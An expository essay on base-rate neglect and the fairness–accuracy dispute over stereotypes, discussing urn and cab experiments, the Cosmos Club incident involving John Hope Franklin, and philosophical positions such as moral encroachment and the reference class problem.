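*Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), one of the replies published with Koehler's review, makes the more radical argument that the fallacy depends on tasks in which information divides clearly into a base rate and facts about the individual. Information in real situations may not divide this way. Suppose an employer knows that an applicant spent five years at a firm with a reputation for careful work. This is a fact about the applicant, but it also places the applicant in a group with its own base rate. If the employer ignores it, it may be impossible to say which of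 the two they have neglected, but ignoring a relevant fact is a mistake in either case.

Economists measure how much weight people give each kind of information with a formula that David Grether introduced in 1980:

odds after the evidence = (likelihood ratio)^a × (odds before the evidence)^b

If a and b are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. A value of b below 1 means that the person gives the base rate too little weight, and a value of a below 1 means the same for the new evidence. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

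log of odds after = a × log of likelihood ratio + b × log of odds before

Researchers give people many problems with different base rates and different evidence, then find the a and b that best fit the answers, but two problems are enough to show the principle. Suppose a computer picks one of two urns with equal probability and draws a green ball, which is four times as likely to come from urn A as from urn B. The correct odds are 4 to 1, but someone answers 2 to 1. The odds before the draw were even, so they have no effect, and 4^a = 2 gives a = 0.5. Now suppose the computer picks urn A only a quarter of the time, so the odds before the draw are 1 to 3, and after another green ball the same person answers that the two urns are equally likely. Then 2 × (1/3)^b = 1, and b is about 0.63.

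Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviewed experiments of this kind and concluded that people give too little weight to both new evidence and base rates, so a and b in Grether's formula are both below 1. Benjamin was surprised that people inferred too little even from small samples. This finding agrees with the caution that psychologists reported in the 1960s, but not with the cab problem, where people rely almost entirely on the witness.

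### The same problem with urns and with cabs

In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025; in print 2026) set out to explain why people are cautious in one problem and overreact in another. Three of the five researchers were economists behind the 2016 model of stereotypes. The team gave two groups of people problems with identical numbers, a comparison they believed nobody had made before.

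In one version, urn A contains 80% green balls and urn B 20%. A computer picks urn A with a probability of 25% and urn B with 75%, then draws a ball, which is green. Of 100 draws, 20 would be green balls from urn A and 15 from urn B, so the chance that the ball came from urn A is 20 in 35, or 57%. The other version is the cab problem, in which 25% of cabs are Green, 75% are Blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab was Green. The same calculation gives a 57% chance that it was. Participants earned a bonus if their answer was within five percentage points of the correct one.

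With urns, the average answer was 52%, slightly too low, but the answers clustered at 25% (the base rate), 50%, and 80% (the share of green balls in urn A). With cabs, many more people answered about 80%, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared.

This is a problem for any account in which people apply one set of weights. In Grether's formula, an answer of 25% means that a is 0 and b is 1, an answer of 80% means the reverse, and an answer of 50% means that both are 0. The average answer of 52% implies an a and b of about 0.3, but hardly anyone uses those weights. Some of the caution reported in Benjamin's review could likewise come from averaging the answers of people who each ignored something different. The 2016 model of stereotypes also has trouble explaining this result, because it uses only frequencies, which were the same in both versions.

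Some people also answered both versions. Those who gave the base rate in one problem tended to give it again in a similar one, so individuals differ in how they approach such questions. But many who gave the base rate in the urn problem switched to the witness's reliability in the cab problem.

### What stands out

Bordalo and colleagues think that people focus on whichever feature of a problem stands out and use only the number that goes with it. People who focus on which urn the computer picked answer 25%, and those who focus on the colour of the ball answer 80%. If nothing stands out, people answer 50%.

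A feature can stand out because of its contrast, meaning how strongly it favours one possibility over the other:

contrast = difference between the figures for the two possibilities ÷ their sum

The definition gives these results for the urn problem:

| What the person thinks about | Figure for urn A | Figure for urn B | Contrast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which urn the computer picked | 25% | 75% | 0.50 | 25% |
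| The colour of the ball | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 80% |
| Both | 20% | 15% | 0.14 | 57% |

The correct approach, which uses both facts, has the least contrast because the base rate favours urn B and the ball favours urn A, so they almost cancel out. Someone looking for a clear answer will therefore find it more easily by using one fact than by using both.

To test the effect of contrast, Bordalo and colleagues set the base rate of urn A at 15% and changed how informative the ball was, which raised the contrast of its colour from 0.4 to 0.8.

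| | Urn A 70% green | Urn A 90% green |
|---|---|---|
| Answered with the base rate | 32.8% | 23.4% |
| Answered with the share of green balls | 15.5% | 22.8% |
| Came within five points of the correct answer | 12.1% | 9.2% |

When the evidence was stronger, more people ignored the base rate, while nearly a quarter still ignored the ball. If people had combined the two facts, most answers would have risen somewhat. The correct answer also changed, from 29% to 61%, so Bordalo and colleagues ran a stricter test that held it constant. They described the urns by the number of balls and kept the proportions fixed. Overreaction was more common when the difference in the number of green balls was larger.

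A feature can also stand out through prominence, meaning that the wording brings it readily to mind. In the urn problem, people read a separate description of each urn and judge which one the ball came from, so their attention goes to the urns. In the cab problem, they read how often the witness is right and judge whether the cab was Green, as the witness said. This draws their attention to whether the evidence matches the possibility they are judging, which is close to what Tversky and Kahneman called representativeness. On this account, resemblance is one of several features that compete for attention, and people rely on it only when it stands out most.

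Bordalo and colleagues tested this by making the urn problem more like the cab problem. They renamed the urns the Green Jar and the Blue Jar, and told people that a marble matched the colour of its jar about 80% of the time. The new wording raised the ratio of 80% answers to 25% answers from 0.8 to 2.2. They also changed the cab problem in the opposite direction, telling people that the court had found the witness "very unreliable" and right "only about 80% of the time". More people then answered with the base rate and fewer with the witness's reliability.

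The change to the jars is the better evidence. Bordalo and colleagues treat the description of the witness as irrelevant because the witness's accuracy rate stayed at 80%. But a sensible person told that a court had found the witness very unreliable might conclude that the test had overstated the witness's accuracy, and so give the report less weight.

Participants explained their answers in their own words, which a language model, GPT-3.5, later classified, and then chose from a list the features they had paid attention to. People who chose only the selection of the urn from the list were 42 percentage points more likely than others to have answered with the base rate. When the wording emphasised matching, the share who reported attending only to the match rose from 7.1% to 17.8%, and the share who reported considering both the urn and the colour fell from 22.1% to 4.0%.

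People gave these reports after answering, so someone who had written 25% may have looked for a reason that fitted it. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the list and trust the written explanations more, but people wrote those after answering too. The changes in wording are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled them. However, researchers can't use the model to calculate prominence in advance. They have to judge which feature a wording emphasises and then check whether people report noticing it. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that people use accident figures in the cab problem because that wording makes the base rate more prominent, whereas Tversky and Kahneman thought people use them because they suggest a cause. The urn experiments don't show which explanation is right.

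Coin tosses gave a similar result. When people compared five heads followed by a tail with six heads, 54% correctly judged the sequences equally likely. When others were told that the first five tosses had been heads and were asked only about the last one, 68% answered correctly, although the question is logically the same. The second wording focused their attention on a single toss rather than on how typical the whole sequence looked.

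### An answer below the base rate

The theory also predicts an error that neither base-rate neglect nor caution would produce. When a question mentions only one possibility, such as "What is the probability that the ball came from urn A?", people may forget that urn B also contains green balls. If they combine the two facts about urn A, they get 25% × 80%, or 20%, which is the probability, before the colour is known, that a ball is both green and from urn A. This answer is below the 25% base rate, even though a green ball is evidence for urn A and should raise the estimate.

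When the question mentioned only urn A, 19.2% of people answered 20%, compared with 7.3% when it mentioned both urns. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had described the same calculation in 1995, although Bordalo and colleagues believed they were the first to identify the error. It was the most common incorrect method in the main 1995 experiment, accounting for 253 of 1,774 answers. Bordalo and colleagues added a reason for the error and a way to make it more frequent.

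The error also limits how much it helps to give counts instead of percentages. Many more people answered correctly with counts when the question mentioned both urns, but when it mentioned only urn A, the most common answer was 20%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's own question ended with "___ out of ___", which reminds people that they need a total to divide by, so their success with counts may partly depend on that reminder.

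### Group figures and personal details

Bordalo and colleagues apply their theory to stereotypes only in passing. They suggest that when people take a man described as a "meek and tidy soul" for a librarian, they concentrate on those traits, imagine a librarian, and neglect everything that might have led him to another job. They did not test this, and none of their experiments involved a social group.

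If the theory applies to people, whether a judgement depends mainly on a group figure or a personal detail should depend on which one the situation draws attention to. This is an inference from problems about urns and cabs. An employer might rely mainly on the group if the application form begins with the applicant's sex or nationality, and mainly on the applicant's record if the form begins with that. In a problem like Tom W.'s, though, more attention to personal details could mean more stereotyping.

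The contrast formula leads to a more specific prediction. In the earlier example, shy people were three times as likely as others to leave a party early, so this behaviour has a contrast of 0.5. Occupation has a contrast of 0.2 for librarians, 40% of whom are shy, and 0.8 for farmers, 10% of whom are shy.

| Person who leaves early | Judged by occupation only | Judged by behaviour only | Judged by both |
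|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 40% | 75% | 67% |
| Farmer | 10% | 75% | 25% |

If occupation and behaviour are equally prominent, people should tend to judge the librarian by the behaviour and the farmer by the occupation. They would then put the chance of shyness at 75% for the librarian and 10% for the farmer, a much larger gap than Bayes' rule justifies.

Mixed evidence could also lead people to rely on the base rate. When Bordalo and colleagues replaced one green ball with five green and four blue ones, the correct answer was still 57%, but the share of people who answered with the base rate rose from 26.5% to 39.8%. An interviewer with nine conflicting impressions of an applicant might likewise ignore them and rely on the stereotype, even if the impressions slightly favoured the applicant.

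Earlier experiments with stereotypes partly support the theory. In problems like the one about whether Paul is a doctor or a nurse, people rarely combined the description with the base rate, much as with the urns. But under the theory, reading an argument for the stereotypical answer should have made students rely on the stereotype more, and it moved some of them towards the base rate instead.

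## Whether expecting the group pattern in an individual is a mistake: the dispute since 2011

If a stereotype works as a base rate, someone who ignores a person's group when forming expectations about them seems to commit base-rate neglect. Yet many people think fairness requires ignoring the group, and the law sometimes requires it too. American courts have rejected the use of base rates to determine guilt, and the European Union has banned insurance premiums based on sex. Philosophers have argued since 2011 about whether fairness and accuracy conflict, and many of them start from the same example, an incident one evening at a club in Washington.

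### A guest taken for an attendant

In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the Black historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner for friends at the Cosmos Club, where he was a member. As he walked through the building, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin patiently suggested that she try a uniformed attendant, and he later wrote that all the attendants were in uniform.

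In *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, Gendler (2011) points out that the woman's mistake does not seem to have been base-rate neglect. Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black men.

Gendler also sets a trap for readers by introducing Franklin only as the author of *From Slavery to Freedom* and expecting them to guess that he is Black. The guess is correct, but a footnote mentions a list of the best books on the history of slavery, and as far as Gendler could tell, none of its seven authors was of African descent. Readers who guessed from the title probably relied on representativeness rather than a base rate.

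Whether the woman's own guess was reasonable depends on how much Franklin's clothes revealed. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 40 Black men in the building, 38 of them attendants and 2 of them members. The odds that any one of them was an attendant were 19 to 1, or 95%. But Franklin was wearing a suit. If members always wear suits, the chance that a Black man in a suit is an attendant depends on how many attendants wear one too:

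| Attendants who wear a suit | Chance that a Black man in a suit is an attendant |
|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| Half | 90% |
| One in ten | 66% |
| One in a hundred | 16% |
| None | 0% |

If Franklin was right about the uniforms, the woman's guess was almost certainly wrong. She had used the base rate and neglected the individuating information, his clothes. Gendler says the case is more complicated than it first appears, and suggests only that the odds were "perhaps" high enough to make the guess rational. The conflict between fairness and accuracy is clearer in an imaginary version of the club where attendants dress like members. The guess would then have a 95% chance of being right, and anyone who objected to it would need a reason other than its odds.

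### Gendler's dilemma

Gendler argues that people who live in a society structured by race, and who reject that structure, must either fail to take in facts about how groups differ or take them in and make the mental effort to control the associations that come with them. If they take in the facts but don't control the associations, they risk treating people as the woman treated Franklin. Gendler concludes that living in such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable".

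Gendler cites experiments on insurance by Philip Tetlock and colleagues as evidence that people do shut out such facts. Most participants thought insurers could legitimately charge more in riskier neighbourhoods. When they learned that the risk was correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial composition, many rejected the practice, especially those who called themselves liberals. Tetlock calls such statistics "forbidden base rates".

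The evidence that controlling associations is mentally tiring comes from Jennifer Richeson and colleagues. White students who had earlier taken the Implicit Association Test met either a Black or a white person, then named the ink colour of words that spell out other colours, a task that requires self-control. They did worse after meeting a Black person, particularly if they had readily associated Black people with negative words on the test. Gendler thinks they had tired themselves by suppressing these associations. But the test measured a general negative association, not knowledge of any statistic, so the result does not show that knowing a true base rate has the same effect.

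Andy Egan reached a similar conclusion in a comment on Gendler's article. According to Madva's *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, both philosophers believe that people face a "tragic normative dilemma", in which they cannot meet all their moral requirements and all their epistemic ones (those concerning knowledge and good reasoning) at once. Their argument relies on evidence that people who know more about common stereotypes also have stronger automatic biases, even if they reject the stereotypes.

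In *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, Madva thinks people should not therefore try to erase this knowledge, but should separate knowing a fact from having it come to mind at the wrong moment. Someone could know that most Black men in the club are attendants, and use the fact to criticise its membership policy, without thinking of it whenever a Black man walks past. Gilbert and Hixon's experiments with busy participants give this some support, since people who presumably knew a stereotype did not always think of it.

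*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* offers another reply, that people can avoid the epistemic costs by changing their local environments. If the imaginary club had 38 Black members as well as 38 Black attendants, the base rate would fall from 95% to 50%, and there would be little expectation left to suppress. However, a visitor who wants her coat can't use this remedy, because the club's committee controls its membership.

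### Whether the stereotype improves the guess

In *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, Puddifoot (2017) accepts that ignoring a real group difference can make people less accurate, but argues that automatically applying a stereotype often does more harm. Once a stereotype comes to mind, it affects what people notice about a person, how they interpret it and what they remember. A woman who has taken Franklin for an attendant might see his walk through the lobby as part of his job and overlook the friends walking with him.

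Puddifoot cites a 1981 experiment by Cohen in which participants all watched the same video of a woman. Those who thought she was a librarian were more likely to remember her glasses, and those who thought she was a waitress were more likely to remember her beer. In a 1976 experiment by Duncan, participants watched one person shove another. When a Black person shoved a white person, 75% called it violent, compared with 17% when a white person shoved a Black person. In 2007 Levinson gave participants a story about a bar fight, and they remembered more aggressive acts by the main character, including acts that were not in the story, when he was named Tyronne than when he was named William.

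These experiments show that stereotypes affect how people handle evidence, but not that people would be more accurate without them. In Cohen's experiment, participants who knew the woman's job beforehand remembered about 7% more of her traits overall. Lee Jussim counts this as a benefit of stereotypes, while Puddifoot replies that a smaller but balanced set of memories is often better than a larger, biased one. The shove in Duncan's experiment was ambiguous, and Bayes' rule allows people to interpret an ambiguous act partly by what they already believe about the person. Duncan's figures are shares of participants, not probabilities, so they can't show whether any one participant's beliefs shifted too far.

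Esponda and colleagues' experiment with dots, where judgments could be checked against true scores, supports Puddifoot's claim that knowing the group can distort how people read the evidence. But the participants also gave the group average too little weight. Distortion is therefore a reason to look at the evidence before learning the group, but not necessarily to ignore the group.

Puddifoot recommends something close to this for hiring. A panel can read anonymous applications while still knowing that women are underrepresented in science. But visitors to a club can't make the people in the lobby anonymous, and they usually know little about them. Puddifoot concedes that a stereotype may improve a guess when other information is scarce, but thinks such cases are "few and far between". They may be rare when people choose colleagues, but they are common among strangers, such as those in the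 lobby.

In a further paper, *Stereotyping*, Puddifoot sets out more conditions that a stereotype must meet before it makes a judgement more accurate. First, it must lead to judgements that fit the statistics. In one American survey, 95% of respondents imagined a Black person when picturing a drug user, although Black and white Americans used drugs at about the same rate. The stereotype must also come to mind when it is relevant. Lisa Sinclair and Ziva Kunda found in 1999 that people stereotyped Black people more after a Black doctor had criticised them, but hurt pride does not make a base rate more useful. Finally, people must weigh the stereotype properly against what they know about the individual. In a 2012 study, doctors who more strongly associated Black patients with ignoring medical advice were less likely to let them explain their symptoms, and so lost information that might have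 corrected the association.

This is a good answer to anyone who defends a particular judgement only by pointing to a real group difference. But the conflict remains in the imaginary club, where the 95% figure is accurate and relevant and there is no other evidence to distort.

### Fair answers and automatic associations

Psychologists have tested which principle people follow. Cao and Banaji, in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment* (2016), told 574 volunteers that one of two people, Jonathan and Elizabeth, was a doctor and the other a nurse. The volunteers rated who was the doctor on a scale from −3 (definitely Jonathan) to 3 (definitely Elizabeth), with 0 meaning both were equally likely. They also took an Implicit Association Test, in which a negative score meant they associated Jonathan more readily with "doctor". They then learned either who the doctor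 was or an irrelevant fact, and answered again.

| What participants learned | Rating before | Rating after | Association score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan is the doctor | −0.34 | −2.42 | −0.43 |
| Elizabeth is the doctor | −0.32 | 2.64 | −0.20 |
| Where each had been on holiday | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.30 |

Before learning who the doctor was, the great majority of people rated the two equally likely to be the doctor, although the average rating leaned slightly towards Jonathan. Their association scores leaned towards him much more strongly. Afterwards, the ratings followed the facts whether the doctor was Jonathan or Elizabeth, but people who had learned that it was Elizabeth still associated Jonathan with the job. Cao and Banaji found the same pattern with a scientist and an artist, and with two invented names, Lapper for a man and Affina for a woman. When both people were men, so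 no stereotype favoured either, the associations did follow the facts.

Cao and Banaji describe the automatic responses as relatively impervious to facts that contradict a stereotype. The table suggests a simpler reading, that both facts had a modest effect but the score had to move further to match the one about Elizabeth. Compared with the holiday facts, learning that Jonathan was the doctor moved the association score by 0.13, and learning that Elizabeth was the doctor moved it by 0.10 in the other direction. When both people were men, the scores after the facts were only −0.06 and 0.10, but they had started near zero. An association is also not quite the same as a belief, so the woman at the club could learn that Franklin was a member, sincerely apologise, and still be quicker to pair his face with a uniform.

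### Condemning a judgement and making it

People may also object to a base-rate judgement in others while making it themselves. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked who was more likely to be a doctor. The statistical answer is the man, because more doctors are men and nurses perform some minor surgery. Only 7% gave this answer, and 93% said that the two were equally likely. Participants then read that someone else had said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was. The average rating was 2.28 on scales from 1 to 7.

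In another study, participants could give person X any part of 30 cents. They gave 10 cents on average if person X had said the man and woman were equally likely to be the doctor, and 4 cents if person X had said the man was more likely.

The disapproval depended on the job. When asked about a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to have the job, and their ratings of person X were close to neutral. The base rate can't fully explain this, since men make up about the same proportion of butchers as of doctors. Cao and colleagues suggest that people may care more about equality in high-status professions.

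To find out what people would estimate themselves, Cao and colleagues told 896 others about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Participants estimated each one's chance of being the doctor, then learned something that one of them had done and estimated again. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses do such a thing, so the researchers could calculate what each participant's second answer should have been by Bayes' rule. These are the averages for those who learned about surgery:

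| Person who performed surgery | Chance of being the doctor by Bayes' rule | Participants' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 87.7% | 86.4% |
| Woman | 72.2% | 78.0% |

Cao and colleagues emphasise how close the columns are, but participants used the base rate about half as much as their own beliefs required. Their answers for the man and the woman differed by 8 points and should have differed by 16. Their beliefs were also cautious, putting the chance that the man was the doctor at 69% before they learned about the surgery. About two thirds of American doctors are men, and if nine in ten nurses are women, the odds that the man is the doctor and the woman the nurse, rather than the reverse, are 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

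In a final study, the same 348 people did both tasks. They first judged how likely it was that someone who had spoken to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot, and gave 90% for a man and 68% for a woman. Later, 79% said that a man and a woman who had each performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and they gave person X an average rating of 3.29. Even the participants who rated person X most harshly had given a man a higher chance of being the pilot than a woman.

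Cao and colleagues offer another explanation for this apparent hypocrisy. Both a sexist and a statistician might say what person X said, and if participants think sexists are more common, they are using a base rate themselves when they think poorly of person X. Some participants may also have thought that only doctors perform surgery, which would make both the man and the woman certainly doctors and person X wrong. Up to two fifths of those asked gave estimates that implied this belief. Finally, each participant judged the evidence about either a man or a woman, so nobody had to treat two people differently for the same act.

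Accuracy and fairness don't always conflict. In 2017 the same three researchers told participants about a charity that invited people to an event based only on whether they were doctors or nurses. Once someone's profession is known, their sex is irrelevant, so ignoring it is both accurate and fair. Participants still rated a female doctor's chance of an invitation at 4.36 out of 7 and a male doctor's at 6.18. Some had probably misread the question as asking how likely a doctor was to be a woman. When the researchers reworded it to prevent this and removed the statements about group differences, the ratings were 5.51 for the female doctor and 5.76 for the male doctor.

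### Whether moral stakes raise the standard of evidence

A teacher who expects half the class to stay home when it rains, because they usually do, does nothing wrong. Basu begins *The Specter of Normative Conflict* with an everyday prediction of this kind and asks whether fairness requires inaccuracy. Moral encroachment, which Basu, Sarah Moss and Renée Bolinger have defended in different forms, is one view on which it does not. Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, defines it as the view that a belief needs more evidence to be justified if it might wrong someone. On this view, the woman in the imaginary club can be both rational and fair, because 95% is not enough to justify her belief.

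Suppose, for example, that mistaking a member for an attendant is c times as bad as failing to recognise an attendant. Believing that the man is an attendant is then worth the risk only if the odds that he is one are better than c to 1. The odds in the club are 19 to 1, so the belief is justified if the mistake is ten times as bad, but not if it is thirty times as bad.

Defenders of moral encroachment disagree about what makes the mistake bad. For Basu, a belief can wrong a person by itself, so the woman could wrong Franklin even if she never handed him her coat check. Moss draws on the idea that knowing something requires ruling out the relevant alternatives. Philosophie.ch's *Don't rush to judgment!* (2022) discusses the club case in these terms. Morality can require the woman to keep in mind that this man may be an exception, and a statistic about the other men can't rule that out.

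Bolinger's argument is about how errors accumulate. If every visitor to the imaginary club follows the statistic, they will all be right about 38 of the 40 Black men and wrong about both Black members, while white members are never misjudged this way. One mistake is a small insult, but the same few people suffer all of them. Bolinger can therefore explain why a rule can be 95% accurate and still be unfair, without claiming that the statistic is false.

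It is harder to say what the woman should think instead. She can stop believing that the man is an attendant and still think he probably is, which is hardly less insulting. If moral encroachment also applies to her estimate of the probability, her estimates will conflict with what she knows about the group. If she lowers her estimate from 95% to 60% for each of the 40 men, her estimates together imply that 24 of them are attendants, but she knows that 38 are. Moral encroachment therefore works better as a rule about what to take for granted, or how to act, than as a rule about probabilities.

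Gardiner rejects moral encroachment and defends evidentialism, the view that only evidence and truth matter to whether a belief is justified. On this view, racist beliefs are irrational because the evidence does not support them or because people have made mistakes in statistical reasoning, not because they are immoral (Journal Entries, *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner*, 2020). This fits the real Cosmos Club case very well, since the woman ignored the evidence of the suit.

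The evidentialist has less to say about the imaginary club, where the evidence does support the 95% figure. One possible answer is that statistics can justify the belief that the man is probably an attendant but not the belief that he is one, just as someone holding a lottery ticket can think it will probably lose without being entitled to conclude that it has lost. The woman's fault would then be treating a probability as a fact. An evidentialist can also blame her for what she does, whatever she believes, because asking "Do you work here?" would take a few seconds and allow for the 5% chance that he doesn't.

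### Which men the statistic is about

Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, places the fault in how people apply a true statistic. Someone who learns a statistic also assumes, often without noticing, where else it will hold, and this assumption can be false even when the statistic is accurate. Munton argues that this flaw can affect statistics about any subject, but that it helps explain why those about social groups cause particular concern.

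Suppose that ten Black friends come to Franklin's dinner. There are now 50 Black men in the building, and 38 of them (76%) are attendants. In the dining room, perhaps 2 of the Black men are attendants and 12 are members or guests, so only 14% are attendants. A visitor who learned the true figure for an ordinary evening, that 95% of the Black men in the club were staff, would be badly wrong to apply it in the dining room. She might make a worse mistake by thinking the figure reflects what Black men are like, when it reflects whom the club had admitted and hired.

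Munton identifies an error that people can make even when their statistic is accurate and they apply Bayes' rule correctly, because neither determines which reference class to use. But her argument does not cover every case. If the visitor meets a man at random in the lobby on an ordinary evening, and the attendants there dress like members, she has applied the statistic where it holds. Anyone who still thinks she has wronged him needs a moral reason like Bolinger's.

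A person who makes one guess about one man may never find out which reference class was best. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that the problem is less serious for someone who makes predictions about many people at once, as statistical and machine-learning systems do. Suppose one rule uses race and gives a Black man in a suit a 5% chance of being a member, while another uses clothes and gives him 95%. Whether Franklin is a member or not, the result is compatible with either figure. But if 200 such men visit over the years, the first rule predicts about 10 members and the second about 190, so counting the members will show that at least one of the rules is wrong. In the real club, where the attendants wore uniforms, the count would have supported the rule based on clothes. In the imaginary one it would support the rule based on race, although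 people who followed that rule would still hand coat checks to both Black members.
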